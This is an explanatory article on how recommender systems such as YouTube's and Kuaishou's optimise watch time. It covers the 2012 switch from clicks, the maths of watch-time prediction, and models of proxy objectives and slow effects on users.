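# Watch-time optimisation in recommender systems and its slow effects on users and public life

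## What is watch-time optimisation, and why did platforms adopt it?

Watch-time optimisation is the practice of choosing what to show people by predicting how long they will watch it. A recommender system, or recommender, is the software that selects and orders items, such as videos or posts, for each user. YouTube, Google's video platform, switched to this approach on 15 March 2012. Until then, its recommender had favoured videos that people were likely to click on, and the company had measured its success in views. After the switch, YouTube prioritised watch time, the time a user spends playing a video. Views fell by about 20 per cent in a single day, according to Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* (2015).

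Cristos Goodrow, the engineer who took charge of YouTube's search and recommendations in early 2011, told Business Insider that his team had used machine learning to maximise clicks. Views rose fast, but users were hopping from one video to the next instead of finishing long ones. Someone looking for footage of a recent fight might click on a thumbnail (the still picture that advertises a video) of a punch landing, find a man in his living room talking about the fight, and go back to try another video. Every attempt added a view, so a long, irritating search scored better than one that quickly found the right video. Some people made their living from such misleading videos, and after YouTube switched to watch time, one creator who had quit a job to make them complained to Goodrow of being unable to pay the mortgage.

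Goodrow had been pressing for the change since September 2011, when he emailed YouTube's leadership to propose watch time as the goal. It took him six months to win the argument, according to *OKR's, YouTube and the Danger of Unintended Consequences*, a blog essay based on John Doerr's management book *Measure What Matters*. YouTube then explained the change to creators in a post called *YouTube Now: Why We Focus on Watch Time* (2012). It wrote that the old ranking had rewarded videos for attracting clicks, while the new one favoured videos that people went on to watch. Adweek's *YouTube Puts More Focus On Time Watched Over Views* (2012) reports that the post appeared in August and that YouTube extended the principle to search results in October.

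The post also said that if people watch more YouTube, "it signals to us that they're happier with the content they've found". This argument relies on revealed preference, the idea that people's behaviour shows what they want.

YouTube said its suggestions would favour videos that increased a viewer's time on the site over the next view and "successive views thereafter". It told creators that what counted was a video's contribution to a longer session, meaning one continuous visit. It therefore warned them against cutting videos short so that viewers would finish more of each one, and against padding them. Even in this first public account, the horizon, meaning the length of time over which consequences count, ran to the end of the visit, although critics sometimes describe watch time as a measure that looks one video ahead. The horizon did not extend to how the viewer would feel the next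 morning or in six months.

YouTube cited less clicking, more watching and an immediate rise in total viewing time as evidence of success. Business Insider reported that average watch time had reached four minutes by May 2012, up from one minute a year earlier. These figures show that the new ranking increased watch time as intended, but not that watch time was the right thing to increase. Goodrow's remark that as many people visited the site as before is a better check because it doesn't rely on watch time, though it is still a weak one.

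### How a recommender picks a video

A platform with millions of videos cannot examine each one closely every time someone opens the app, so large recommenders work in two stages. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016) describes YouTube's version. The first stage, candidate generation, narrows the whole collection to a small set of videos that might interest the user. Lecture slides on the paper by del Río (2016) put the size of this set in the hundreds. The second stage, ranking, scores each video in the set and puts the highest-scoring ones at the top.

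The first stage has to be fast and can let through some poor matches, while the second can use a more complex model because it has few items left to score, as *A Privacy Preserving System for Movie Recommendations Using Federated Learning* (2023) explains for a film recommender of the same design. One simple way to find candidates is to look at which videos the same people watch. YouTube's 2010 recommender did this by counting how often users watched a given pair of videos within a short period, usually 24 hours, according to *Recommender systems in industrial contexts* (2012).

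Neither stage defines a good recommendation. Someone has to choose a number for the system to maximise, which engineers call the reward. *On component interactions in two-stage recommender systems* (2021) lists a user's rating, a click and watch time as possible rewards for the same system. In these terms, YouTube's 2012 change was a change of reward. YouTube's engineers did not choose it themselves. Asked at a 2017 conference how his team decided what to aim for, Covington called it a product decision: "Product tells us that we want to increase this metric". A Bloomberg investigation, reprinted in the Daily Herald as *YouTube executives ignored warnings, letting toxic videos run rampant* (2019), includes his answer. The next section explains how a system learns to predict and maximise watch time.

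The unit of measurement here is the impression, one showing of one item to one user, whether or not the user notices it. Todd Beaupré, YouTube's senior director of growth and discovery, gave an example in a September 2026 interview reported by the trade publication PPC Land. A creator believed a viewer was not getting the channel's new uploads. With the viewer's permission, Beaupré's team checked the logs and found that YouTube had recommended those uploads 19 times without the viewer noticing.

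Watch time can be measured per impression, per session or per day, and the choice affects which video ranks higher. A half-hour lecture may get more minutes per impression than a three-minute song, but if people stop watching after the lecture and play ten more songs after the first, the song leads to more minutes per session. Watch time is one kind of engagement, which covers all the behaviour a platform records, including clicks, likes, comments and shares. Engagement-based ranking orders items by how much of this behaviour the platform expects them to produce.

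Platforms decide whether to keep a change by running an A/B test. They divide live users at random into two groups, give each group a different version of the system, and compare the results. Because the groups are random, a large enough difference between them is probably due to the version. YouTube now lets creators run a similar test on several titles for one video, and PPC Land reports that since December 2025 it has picked the winner by watch time per impression. A title that attracts clicks does badly in such a test if viewers soon leave. YouTube began favouring watch time in 2012 to address the same problem. However, the result of an A/B test doesn't include anything that happens after the test ends.

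### The billion-hour target

Watch time suited YouTube's business at least as well as it suited viewers. The longer a person watches a video, the more chances YouTube has to insert advertisements, and the longer they stay on the site, the more advertisements they see in total. Business Insider gave this as a reason for the change, alongside the benefit to users. Creators who could hold an audience shared in the revenue, so they had a reason to upload more, which gave viewers more to watch. On this account, users, creators and advertisers all want watch time to rise, but that depends on the inference in YouTube's post. If viewers would rather have spent some of the extra minutes otherwise, those minutes still bring in advertising revenue without benefiting the viewers.

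In the autumn of 2012 Salar Kamangar, then YouTube's chief executive, and his lieutenants set a target of one billion hours of watch time a day by the end of 2016. That would have equalled about a fifth of the time people spent watching television, according to The Information, and managers told employees that the target ranked above every other measure, including revenue. 9to5Google, summarising the same reporting, put the starting point at 100 million hours a day, so reaching the target required growth of roughly 78 per cent a year. Daily viewing had passed 300 million hours by December 2014 and, according to an unnamed source, 500 million by July 2015. YouTube reached one billion in October 2016, and Goodrow celebrated it in *You know what's cool?* (2017) as a measure of people's enjoyment.

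In February 2026 Goodrow testified in a Los Angeles jury trial over whether YouTube and Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, were responsible for a young woman's mental health problems. Her lawyer pressed him on the billion-hour target. *YouTube exec says goal was viewer value not addiction* (The Star, 2026) reports that he replied that "YouTube is not designed to maximise time" and that the aim was to give people the most value. The two sides were arguing about a proxy objective, a measurable quantity that an organisation optimises in place of the thing it wants. YouTube did set out to increase watch time. Its defence is that watch time stood in for value, but how well it did so is an empirical question that depends little on the company's intentions.

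### The case for watch time

Watch time has been hard to displace because it has real merits as a proxy. One is that it is difficult to fake. A misleading thumbnail can win a click, but it cannot keep a disappointed person watching for twenty minutes. The protection is incomplete, and Beaupré himself described viewers who sit through a video waiting for a payoff that never comes. Creators can learn to string people along in this way, but doing so takes more work than writing a false title.

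Platforms can also measure watch time for everyone who plays a video without asking them for anything, whereas most people never fill in a survey and many rarely press the like button. When YouTube later added satisfaction surveys to its ranking, too few people answered, so it trained a model to predict how the rest would have answered (Goodrow, *On YouTube's recommendation system*, 2021).

Watch-time optimisation did fix the problem that prompted the switch, but creators still have a reason to use clickbait. In August 2026 YouTube began counting a public view from a video's first frame, so people who leave at once now add to the total, and at least one prominent creator argued that this makes clickbait easier to use (The Next Web, *YouTube view counts will rise on 24 August*, 2026). YouTube still relies on watch hours for ordinary videos when deciding who can join its revenue-sharing programme.

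Goodrow's 2021 post also gives evidence in favour of watch time. When YouTube demoted salacious and tabloid-style videos, he wrote, total watch time rose by 0.5 per cent over two and a half months. If that is right, such videos can reduce total viewing in the long run, and a platform that measures watch time over a long enough period has a self-interested reason to demote them. However, the gain is small, and YouTube published no data that outsiders could use to check it.

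Watch time is most convincing as a way to compare two videos for the same person. In Goodrow's example, a tennis fan watches twenty minutes of Wimbledon highlights and a few seconds of match analysis, and it is hard to doubt that the fan preferred the highlights. The 2012 post combined this inference with a much larger one, that more watching is better for the viewer. The fan's choice helps show what should fill an evening's viewing, but it is no evidence that someone who watches three hours a day is better off than they would be watching one.

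### Slow effects

In the same 2021 post, Goodrow gave a counterexample from his own life, saying he had sometimes stayed up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language. Those minutes look like any others in the log, and the regret comes the next day, after the session has ended.

A session's watch time can fail to capture effects that appear fairly quickly, such as regret, and others that build up over weeks or months. Opening the app may become a habit that is hard to break. Sleep and mood may get worse or better, and political attitudes may drift. Each of these slower effects could be good, bad or too small to detect.

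Other effects fall on public life, including on people who never use the platform. The ranking influences what creators produce, because they make more of what gets shown. By the time of YouTube's August 2012 post, some creators had begun to shorten their videos and others to lengthen them, based on guesses about the new system. Beliefs can spread from viewers to the people they talk to. Political opponents may also come to dislike each other more, which political scientists call affective polarisation and distinguish from disagreement over policy. Researchers call it a spillover when a change in one user's recommendations affects other users, creators or the public. An ordinary A/B test is poorly suited to detecting spillovers because they reach both the test and control groups.

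Around 2017, YouTube's engineers spent at least a year on a plan to pay creators according to how many people watched their videos and for how long, whether or not the videos carried advertisements. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, rejected it. Two people familiar with the discussion told Bloomberg that he feared the plan would lead YouTube to show people more of what they already believed. Another person attributed the decision to the complexity of the payments. One person involved thought the plan would have made the conspiracy theorist Alex Jones one of the site's highest-paid stars.

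*YouTube Now Tracks 'Quality Watch Time'* (Bergen and Shaw, 2019) reported that critics inside and outside YouTube said watch time rewarded outlandish and offensive videos. The company later added measures meant to capture quality. Goodrow answered in 2021 that YouTube had seen no evidence that such "borderline" videos were more engaging on average than others. Disputes like this one often combine three claims that need separate evidence: that the objective leaves something out, that the omission causes harm, and that a particular change would reduce the harm. When YouTube switched from clicks to watch time in 2012, it could check much of this from its own logs. The view count ignored whether anyone watched, users were abandoning videos, and within weeks of the switch they were watching for longer. Slow effects can't be checked this way. A reward can leave out well-being without lowering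 it, and changing the reward may not change the habits and the supply of videos that developed under the old one.

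## How does a recommender learn to maximise watch time?

A recommender has to rank videos before the user has watched them, so it ranks them by predicted watch time. Engineers train a model on logs of which videos users were shown and how many seconds of each they watched. The model learns which combinations of user, video and circumstances, such as the time of day or the device, tend to go with long watches. When someone opens the app, the model estimates how many seconds of each candidate video they would watch.

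The obvious way to train such a model, which is to have it predict seconds directly and penalise the square of its error, works poorly for a page of thumbnails. Most impressions there produce zero seconds of watch time because nobody clicks, while a few produce an hour, and squaring the errors lets those few dominate the training. Covington and colleagues used a different method in their 2016 paper on YouTube's recommender.

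### How odds come to stand for seconds

YouTube's engineers used logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes such as whether a user clicks. It estimates a probability p, which can also be written as odds, p/(1 − p), so a probability of 0.75 means odds of 3. Ordinarily every training example counts once. In YouTube's version, an impression that led to a watch counts in proportion to the seconds watched, and an ignored impression counts once. *Predicting Watch Time like YouTube via Weighted Logistic Regression*, a blog post that gives a formal derivation, notes that many readers of YouTube's paper had wondered why this works.

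Take N impressions that look identical to the model, of which k led to a watch, and let S be the total seconds watched. The model must give all of them the same p, and training picks the p that minimises

−[S × log p + (N − k) × log(1 − p)].

At the minimum the slope is zero, so S/p = (N − k)/(1 − p), which rearranges to

p/(1 − p) = S/(N − k).

The true average watch time per impression is S/N. The odds are S/(N − k), where k is the number of watched impressions. If few people click, the two are nearly equal.

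Suppose YouTube shows a video 1,000 times and 20 people watch it for 300 seconds each. The odds are 6,000/980, or about 6.1, while the true average is 6.0 seconds per showing. This 2 per cent overestimate hardly affects the ranking because the estimates for other videos with low click rates are too high by similarly small amounts. The formula also gives a low score to the kind of clickbait that led YouTube to drop clicks as its goal. A misleading thumbnail that attracts 100 clicks in 1,000 showings but holds people for only ten seconds each gets odds of 1,000/900, or about 1.1.

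### Why autoplay breaks the formula

TikTok, YouTube Shorts and similar apps fill the screen with one video and start it automatically, so there are no ignored thumbnails to count. If every impression counted as a watch, the number of unwatched impressions, N − k, would be zero and the odds would be infinite. Engineers therefore have to decide which plays count as watches and which count as skips.

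Suppose 900 of 1,000 people stay for 20 seconds and the other 100 swipe away at once. The odds are 18,000/100 = 180, ten times the true average of 18 seconds. The size of this error depends on the share of people who stay, as a second autoplaying video shows, so it can change the order in which videos are ranked. If every video had the same tenfold error, the order would stay the same.

| Video | Watched, out of 1,000 | Seconds per watch | True average | Odds |
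|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbnail on a page | 20 | 300 | 6 | 6.1 |
| Autoplay, first video | 900 | 20 | 18 | 180 |
| Autoplay, second video | 500 | 60 | 30 | 60 |

The second autoplaying video earns more watch time per impression, but ranking by the odds places it far below the first. Multiplying the odds by the share of people who skip corrects this mistake and turns 180 back into 18, though the system must then predict that share as well.

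In *Deconfounding Duration Bias in Watch-time Prediction for Video Recommendation*, Zhan, Pei and colleagues (2022) adapted the method in this way for Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app. They counted a viewing as positive if it was longer than 60 per cent of all viewings. On Kuaishou's logs, the adapted method ordered 69 per cent of pairs of viewings correctly by watch time, compared with 68 per cent for predicting seconds directly, but its average error in watch time was more than twice as large.

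Liu, Han and colleagues (2025) got a much worse result for weighted logistic regression in *Relative Advantage Debiasing for Watch-Time Prediction in Short-Video Recommendation*, which used a smaller public dataset from the same app. The method ordered fewer than half of the pairs correctly, which is worse than chance. Differences in the data and set-up may explain the gap. Either way, the method's success on a page of thumbnails is a poor guide to how well it will work in an autoplaying feed.

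### Long videos collect more seconds

Long videos collect more watch time whatever their merit, which engineers call duration bias. A bored viewer may watch 40 seconds of a ten-minute video, while a delighted viewer of a 15-second video can watch only 15 seconds unless it plays again. Zhan and colleagues examined more than 20 billion viewings on Kuaishou and found that watch time rose with video length. Over 11 months, the app also increasingly showed longer videos, a shift the researchers attribute to the goal of maximising watch time.

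This can reinforce itself. If longer videos get more impressions, they supply more of the training data, and the model learns to predict them better than short ones. Weighted logistic regression makes this worse because longer watches count for more in training.

Some of the effect of length is real, though, because if two videos interest a user equally, the longer one will probably get more seconds. A model that predicts seconds should account for this. Zhan and colleagues wanted to keep this effect while removing the influence of length on which videos the system shows. Their method, D2Q ("duration-deconfounded quantile-based"), groups videos of similar length and trains the model to predict each watch's quantile, which is the share of watches in the group that were no longer than this one.

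For example, suppose the log has five watches of videos about 15 seconds long (3, 5, 8, 12 and 15 seconds) and five watches of videos about five minutes long (10, 20, 40, 90 and 240 seconds). A 12-second watch in the first group has a quantile of 0.8, because four of the five watches were no longer than that. A 40-second watch in the second group has a quantile of 0.6, so the short video did better for its length even though it was watched for fewer seconds.

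To rank new videos, D2Q predicts a quantile for each one and looks up the matching number of seconds in that video's group. A prediction of 0.8 for the short video becomes 12 seconds and one of 0.6 for the long video becomes 40, so the long video still ranks higher. D2Q changes how the model learns from videos of different lengths, but the system still ranks by seconds. A platform that cared more about how well a video held its audience could rank by quantile instead.

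In a 24-hour A/B test on Kuaishou with more than 15 million users in each group, a version of D2Q with 30 length groups raised total watch time by 0.75 per cent compared with predicting seconds directly, while the adapted YouTube method raised it by 0.18 per cent. Zhan and colleagues call their gain remarkable because a typical improvement to the app's algorithms adds about 0.1 per cent. Likes, follows, shares and comments did not change significantly. The test could not detect effects that take longer than a day to appear.

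The predictions were still rough. On past data, the same version put about 71 per cent of pairs in the right order, up from 68 per cent for direct prediction. Adding more groups helped only up to a point, because very narrow groups contain too few watches to give a reliable distribution.

### What newer methods add

D2Q gives one number for each video and no indication of how reliable it is. *Tree based Progressive Regression Model for Watch-Time Prediction in Short-video Recommendation* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2023) replaced the single prediction with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the user will watch for more than five seconds and, if so, for more than twenty. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.6 that a watch will last more than five seconds and, if it does, a probability of 0.5 that it will last more than twenty. Then 40 per cent of watches should end within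 five seconds, 30 per cent should last between five and twenty, and 30 per cent should last longer. If watches in these ranges average 2, 10 and 40 seconds, the expected watch time is 0.4 × 2 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.3 × 40 = 15.8 seconds.

The same probabilities show how spread out the possible outcomes are, and training penalises predictions that are too uncertain. Kuaishou adopted the method after it raised watch time by more than 0.2 per cent and reduced negative feedback.

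*Explicit Uncertainty Modeling for Video Watch Time Prediction* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adds a second output to the model, which estimates confidence in the watch-time prediction. During training, the system blends the prediction with the correct answer, giving the correct answer more weight when confidence is low. This alone would push confidence to zero, because the blend would then always equal the correct answer, so the method also penalises low confidence. In an A/B test, it raised watch time by 0.31 per cent.

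The other method, from Liu and colleagues at ByteDance, which developed TikTok, compares each watch with two sets of watches. Comparing it with other people's watches of the same video adjusts for the video's length and popularity. Comparing it with the same user's watches of videos of similar length adjusts for the fact that some people watch patiently and others swipe quickly. If a watch was longer than 80 per cent of the first set and 60 per cent of the second, the method would, with equal weights, give it a combined score of about 0.78. On the public dataset, the method's average error was about 9 per cent lower than D2Q's.

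Work published in 2026 pays more attention to the full range of possible watch times. *Hierarchical Exponential-Gaussian Mixtures for Watch-Time Distribution Prediction* (2026) explains that an average can mislead because watch times cluster near zero, where people swipe away, and at other points where people watch part of a video, finish it or replay it. Two one-minute videos may both average 30 seconds if everybody watches half of the first, while half the audience leaves the second at once and the rest stay to the end.

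In *Beyond a Scalar*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) therefore predict the chance and timing of four outcomes. A viewing that stops before 30 per cent of the video's length is an early exit, one that stops between 30 and 90 per cent is a partial watch, one that stops within 10 per cent of the full length is a completion, and anything longer is "overplay". The platform can then rank videos by whichever outcome it chooses without retraining the main model. On three public datasets, the method's average error was 1.9 to 8.5 per cent lower than that of the best of nine earlier methods. But the logs do not show whether an overplay viewer chose to watch again or looked away while the video looped.

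### How several predictions become one score

Watch time is rarely the only thing a platform predicts. YouTube lists clicks, watch time, survey responses, shares, likes and dislikes among its signals, and says that listing a formula would not be enough to make the system transparent. Meta's *Facebook Video AI system* describes separate predictions of whether a user will watch a video for more than 30 seconds and whether they will click "Show more". The first prediction uses how often the user has watched videos of similar length for more than 30 seconds, so Facebook makes some allowance for duration.

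Recommenders often combine such predictions in a weighted sum. The system multiplies each prediction by a weight the platform chose and adds the results. Suppose a platform gives 1 point for each expected second of watching, 200 for a like, 500 for a comment and −1,000 for a dislike. One video has an expected watch time of 40 seconds and a 2 per cent chance of a like, 0.1 per cent of a comment and 0.5 per cent of a dislike. Its score is 40 + 4 + 0.5 − 5 = 39.5. Another has an expected watch time of 30 seconds and a 5 per cent chance of a like, 0.4 per cent of a comment and 0.1 per cent of a dislike. It scores 30 + 10 + 2 − 1 = 41 and ranks higher.

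These weights are invented, but any real set also determines how much each action counts relative to the others. Here a like counts as much as 200 seconds of watching, and no data could show that this is the correct value. A platform can try different weights in A/B tests, but it still has to decide which result counts as better. Kuaishou's test of D2Q used watch time as the main measure and treated likes, follows, shares and comments as constraints. Zhan and colleagues explain that people can like videos on several platforms, whereas platforms compete for the same limited viewing time.

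The best-known published weights come from Twitter, now X, which released much of its ranking code in 2023. Its feed consists mainly of posts, but the principle is the same. According to the newsletter article *X just open-sourced its algorithm again. This time it's one model*, a report had a weight of about −369 and a reply that the post's author then engaged with had a weight of +75, so one expected report cancels out about five such replies.

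The article calls the file with these weights leaked, but the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us* refers to a file on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, that had already changed once since the release. The analysis describes the high weight on negative feedback as useful because it lets users improve their feeds by marking what they don't want. It also warns that platforms change their weights often, so a published list soon goes out of date.

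X has since replaced much of that system. In the notes to its code release of 15 May 2026, one of the most recent by any large platform, X (2026) describes a feed that mixes posts from followed accounts with posts from elsewhere. A transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, ranks all the posts. X adapted it from Grok-1, a language model made by xAI. The transformer predicts the probabilities of 19 kinds of engagement, and each post's score is still a weighted sum, with negative weights for unwelcome reactions.

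*X Releases Timeline Algorithm*, from heise online, pointed out that X's January 2026 code release also did not reveal which user interactions the company had trained the model on, or from what period. The score multiplies the model's predictions by the weights, and nobody outside X can fully check those predictions without the training data.

### From one video to a whole session

All these methods score each impression separately, but YouTube announced in 2012 that it would also credit a video for the viewing that followed it. Reinforcement learning can train a system to do this.

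In reinforcement learning, a system takes a series of actions and learns to maximise the total reward that follows, not just the reward for the next action. In a recommender, each action is a choice of video, and the reward might be the seconds watched. The system also needs information about the user's situation, such as what they have just watched or skipped, because they may watch a video at the start of a session but skip the same one at the end.

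Designers usually make later rewards count for less by multiplying them by a discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1. The total for a session is then

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the watch time of the next video, r₂ that of the one after it, and so on.

Suppose video A would hold a user for 60 seconds, after which the user would leave. Video B would hold the same user for 40 seconds and lead to three more videos of 40 seconds each. If the discount factor γ is 0, only the next video counts, so A scores 60 and B scores 40. If γ is 0.9, A still scores 60, while B scores 40 + 36 + 32.4 + 29.2, or about 138. The predicted watch time for the next video is the same in both cases, but the system ranks B higher in the second because the reward covers more of the session.

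The system must choose each video before the rest of the session has happened, so it relies on a learned estimate called a value. The value of showing a video in a given situation is the expected reward from that video plus γ times the value of the situation that follows. After each video, the system adds the reward it received to γ times its estimate for the new situation, and moves its old estimate toward that sum. If sessions often end after a certain kind of video, the system gradually lowers the values of the earlier choices that led to it.

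The recommender has to learn much of this from logs, which makes the learning harder than the example suggests. The logs contain only sessions produced by earlier versions, so they may hold little evidence about a sequence that those versions rarely showed. Users also leave for reasons unrelated to the videos, such as a bus arriving at their stop. The longer the delay between a choice and its reward, the more this noise affects the reward, which gives engineers a practical reason to keep the horizon short.

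Unless the designers add something else, the reward stops when the user closes the app. Some platforms have tried rewarding the recommender when users return on later days (discussed in a later section).

### What generative recommenders aim for

Most of the systems described so far choose from a list of existing candidates. A generative recommender treats a user's history as a sequence, much as a language model treats text, and produces the next item step by step. Liu and colleagues (2026) describe versions that generate text, codes that identify items, or predictions of the user's next actions. Some related systems generate a watch-time prediction in the same way. Others produce several candidates and use a learned watch-time reward to choose among them.

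A learned reward comes from a separate model that uses past logs to predict how long the user would watch each candidate. The system favours the candidates with the highest predictions. If the model overrates a certain kind of video, the recommender will tend to choose more of it, at least until new logs correct the estimate. A generative recommender with this kind of reward finds candidates differently from YouTube's 2016 model but has the same goal.

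### What a perfect prediction would leave out

Better models could remove most of the errors described above. But even if a system could predict to the second how long each person would watch each video, its predictions would not show why they watched. Wu and colleagues note that recorded watch time can include minutes when the user has left the device unattended. In *Mend the Measurement Gap*, a Google paper about YouTube Shorts, Chang, Montazer and colleagues (2026) point out that a long watch may reflect enjoyment or just passive viewing. A short one may mean that the user disliked the video or quickly got what they wanted from it.

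Their system tries to separate these cases. One part predicts the user's behaviour from only the video's length, the session and the user's habits. The other estimates the behaviour that this prediction doesn't explain, and divides it into how much the user watches, how actively they respond, and whether the response is positive or negative. It learns from likes, dislikes and survey answers as well as from watching. The ranking score uses how much the user watches and whether the response is positive or negative, but leaves out how actively they respond, since an active response may be an angry one.

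In a 14-day A/B test, the system raised YouTube Shorts' main measure of viewer enjoyment by 2.67 per cent. The paper does not define that measure, so outsiders cannot tell how much of it is based on what viewers said and how much on what they did. Chang and colleagues do explain that the "value" their model estimates concerns one user's response to one video, as distinct from long-term value to the user. Even a perfect forecast of watch time would not capture the regret a user may feel after staying up late watching random videos.

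## Why can a session-level reward miss effects that take months?

A reward based on a session's watch time can miss effects in three ways. Suppose someone watches videos until two in the morning. Watch time may leave out part of what the viewer values, because the last hour counts in full even if the viewer got nothing from it. An effect may also come after the measurement ends, as when the viewer tires of the app and deletes it four months later. Finally, the effect may fall on other people, such as those who see more videos of the same kind because other creators copied what did well.

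These problems need different remedies. Asking viewers what they valued might reveal the wasted hour, but not a loss that takes four months to develop. A longer test might reveal that loss but miss a change in what creators make if everyone in the test sees the new videos.

### An impulsive self and a reflective self

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a feed to a bowl of crisps at a party. A guest who empties the bowl may love crisps, or may be hoping that the host will move it. A host who looks only at how fast the crisps disappear will refill the bowl either way. The platform in their model aims only to make its users happy, so any failure comes from misreading their behaviour rather than from needing advertising revenue.

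The model splits each user into two decision-makers. A reflective self decides whether to open the app and receives the value of what the user watches. An impulsive self reacts to each item as it ends. If the item appealed to the impulsive self, the user starts the next one without considering whether to leave. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to stay.

Kleinberg and his co-authors describe a feed with four numbers. The average value of an item to the reflective self is v, and the value of whatever the user would otherwise do in that time is W. After each item, the reflective self still wants more with probability q. The probability that an item hooks the impulsive self is p, which they call "moreishness".

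A session then has two parts. The reflective self enjoys 1/(1 − q) items on average, each with a net value of v − W. After that it has had enough, but the user keeps watching until an item fails to hook the impulsive self. This adds p/(1 − p) items on average, each of which costs W and gives nothing back. In total,

average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

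Raising either q or p makes sessions longer, but raising q also makes them better, provided items are worth more than the alternative, while raising p makes them worse. The table uses invented values, with W = 1 throughout, to show three changes that each double session length.

| Feed | p | q | v | Items per session | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.9 | 3 | 10 | 20 |
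| Interest lasts longer | 0 | 0.95 | 3 | 20 | 40 |
| Harder to stop | 0.91 | 0.9 | 3 | 20 | 10 |
| Interest lasts longer, items worth less | 0 | 0.95 | 1.4 | 20 | 8 |

A platform that measures only session length cannot distinguish the last three rows. The bottom row is like a long series of instructional videos when one short video would have been enough. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the feed with the longest sessions is strictly worse for the user than the best available feed, it must either be more moreish or hold the user's interest longer with less valuable items.

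They also show that maximising session length does little damage when no item is very moreish and all items are about equally valuable. Some moreishness can even go with a better feed, since videos that are hard to stop watching are often good. Suppose an item's value rises with its moreishness, so that v = 3 + p, and q stays at 0.9. Net value then peaks at about 25, when p is 0.68 and sessions last about 12 items. But session length keeps rising until p reaches 0.97, where sessions last about 40 items and the user gains nothing. If the platform raises p any further, the reflective self stops opening the app and use drops from its maximum to zero, which Kleinberg and colleagues call going "cold turkey".

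Within a single feed, longer sessions are always worse if p is greater than q and items are worth less than twice the alternative. If p is greater than q but items are worth more than that, longer sessions may be better up to some length and then get worse, because most of the viewing in a very long session probably took place after the reflective self wanted to stop. If q is greater than p and items are worth more than twice the alternative, longer sessions are always better.

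This model is theoretical, and a platform cannot read p or v from its logs. The model also treats the reflective self's judgement as what the user really wants, which is debatable because people sometimes disapprove afterwards of an evening they enjoyed. A later section covers the evidence on whether, and by how much, users watch more than they want to.

### When a proxy leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines what happens when a system maximises a proxy objective that omits part of what its designers care about. One of its examples is a content feed scored on four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The designers want to maximise the sum of the four scores. Because attention and screen space are limited, the squares of the scores cannot add up to more than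 100.

Suppose a system measures only revenue and engagement quality, which each start with a score of 1, while two unmeasured outcomes each start at 7. These invented scores add up to 16, and none can go below zero. The system raises the two measured scores by reducing the other two equally. This helps at first, and the total reaches its maximum of 20 when every score is 5. But the two measured scores can still rise, so the system continues until they are about 7.1 each and the other two are zero. The total is then about 14.1, which is lower than at the start.

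The floor at zero limits the loss in this example. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that without such a limit, the true total eventually falls below any level one cares to name, whichever attributes the designers put in the proxy. Their proof requires several conditions:

- The designers value every attribute, and more of any attribute uses up more of a limited resource.
- Changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, for every level u, the set of feasible states worth at least u is compact, meaning closed and bounded.)
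- At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough to outweigh the gains elsewhere.
- The system goes on maximising the same proxy indefinitely.

The reward for any real feed omits attributes that people value. Users' time is also limited, so an hour of video at one in the morning means an hour less sleep. But a badly run feed can improve in several respects at once, as YouTube's did when it stopped rewarding misleading thumbnails. Improving one attribute need not worsen another until the obvious mistakes are fixed. How far an omitted attribute can fall depends on the attribute. Users can limit some of their own losses by leaving, but that doesn't protect trust in public institutions.

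Real feeds fit the last condition least well, because platforms keep changing their objectives. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that regular changes can guarantee improvement if the proxy always includes the attributes that matter most at the time, the system lowers other attributes only when doing so raises the proxy, and the world changes slowly compared with the updates. But designers can make the right update only if they notice that something outside the proxy is getting worse, which may take a long time when the effects are slow.

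The theorem is closely related to Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which holds that a measure tends to stop tracking a goal once people make the measure their target. Minutes watched may correlate with satisfaction among the videos a platform already has, but a system that searches for whatever produces minutes will also find videos that produce them without satisfying anyone. The law doesn't predict how large the gap between watch time and satisfaction will become, or how soon.

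### Losses that arrive after the test

A platform could pick the wrong feed by measuring minutes for too short a time, even if minutes were exactly what it should want. In an invented example, feed A yields 30 minutes of viewing per user per day. Feed B starts at 33 minutes, but its use falls by 0.5 per cent each week as people tire of it.

| Week | Feed A, minutes a day | Feed B, minutes a day | B's lead in total minutes per user so far |
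|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 32.8 | 41 |
| 20 | 30 | 30.0 | 207 |
| 40 | 30 | 27.1 | −6 |
| 52 | 30 | 25.6 | −319 |

B beats A by almost 10 per cent in a two-week A/B test. After about 19 weeks, B's daily use drops to A's level and then stays below it. After about 40 weeks, B's total use is also lower than A's.

The two-week test does record a small part of the loss. B's daily use falls by 0.165 minutes, or about ten seconds, between the first week and the second. Suppose the platform tests each feed on 10,000 people, and a person's daily average typically changes by 20 minutes from one week to the next. Chance would then typically produce a difference of about 0.28 minutes between the two groups' weekly changes, which is more than the decline itself. The platform would need about 230,000 people in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the decline, whereas B's lead of nearly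 three minutes would be easy to detect with 10,000.

Large platforms can run tests of that size, but they would still have to interpret the decline. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Most of them agreed that the effect of a change often shifts after the first few days as its novelty wears off, and one platform discards those days for this reason. With two weeks of data, a platform could not tell whether a decline of ten seconds a day was fading novelty that would level off at 32 minutes or the start of a fall to 25.

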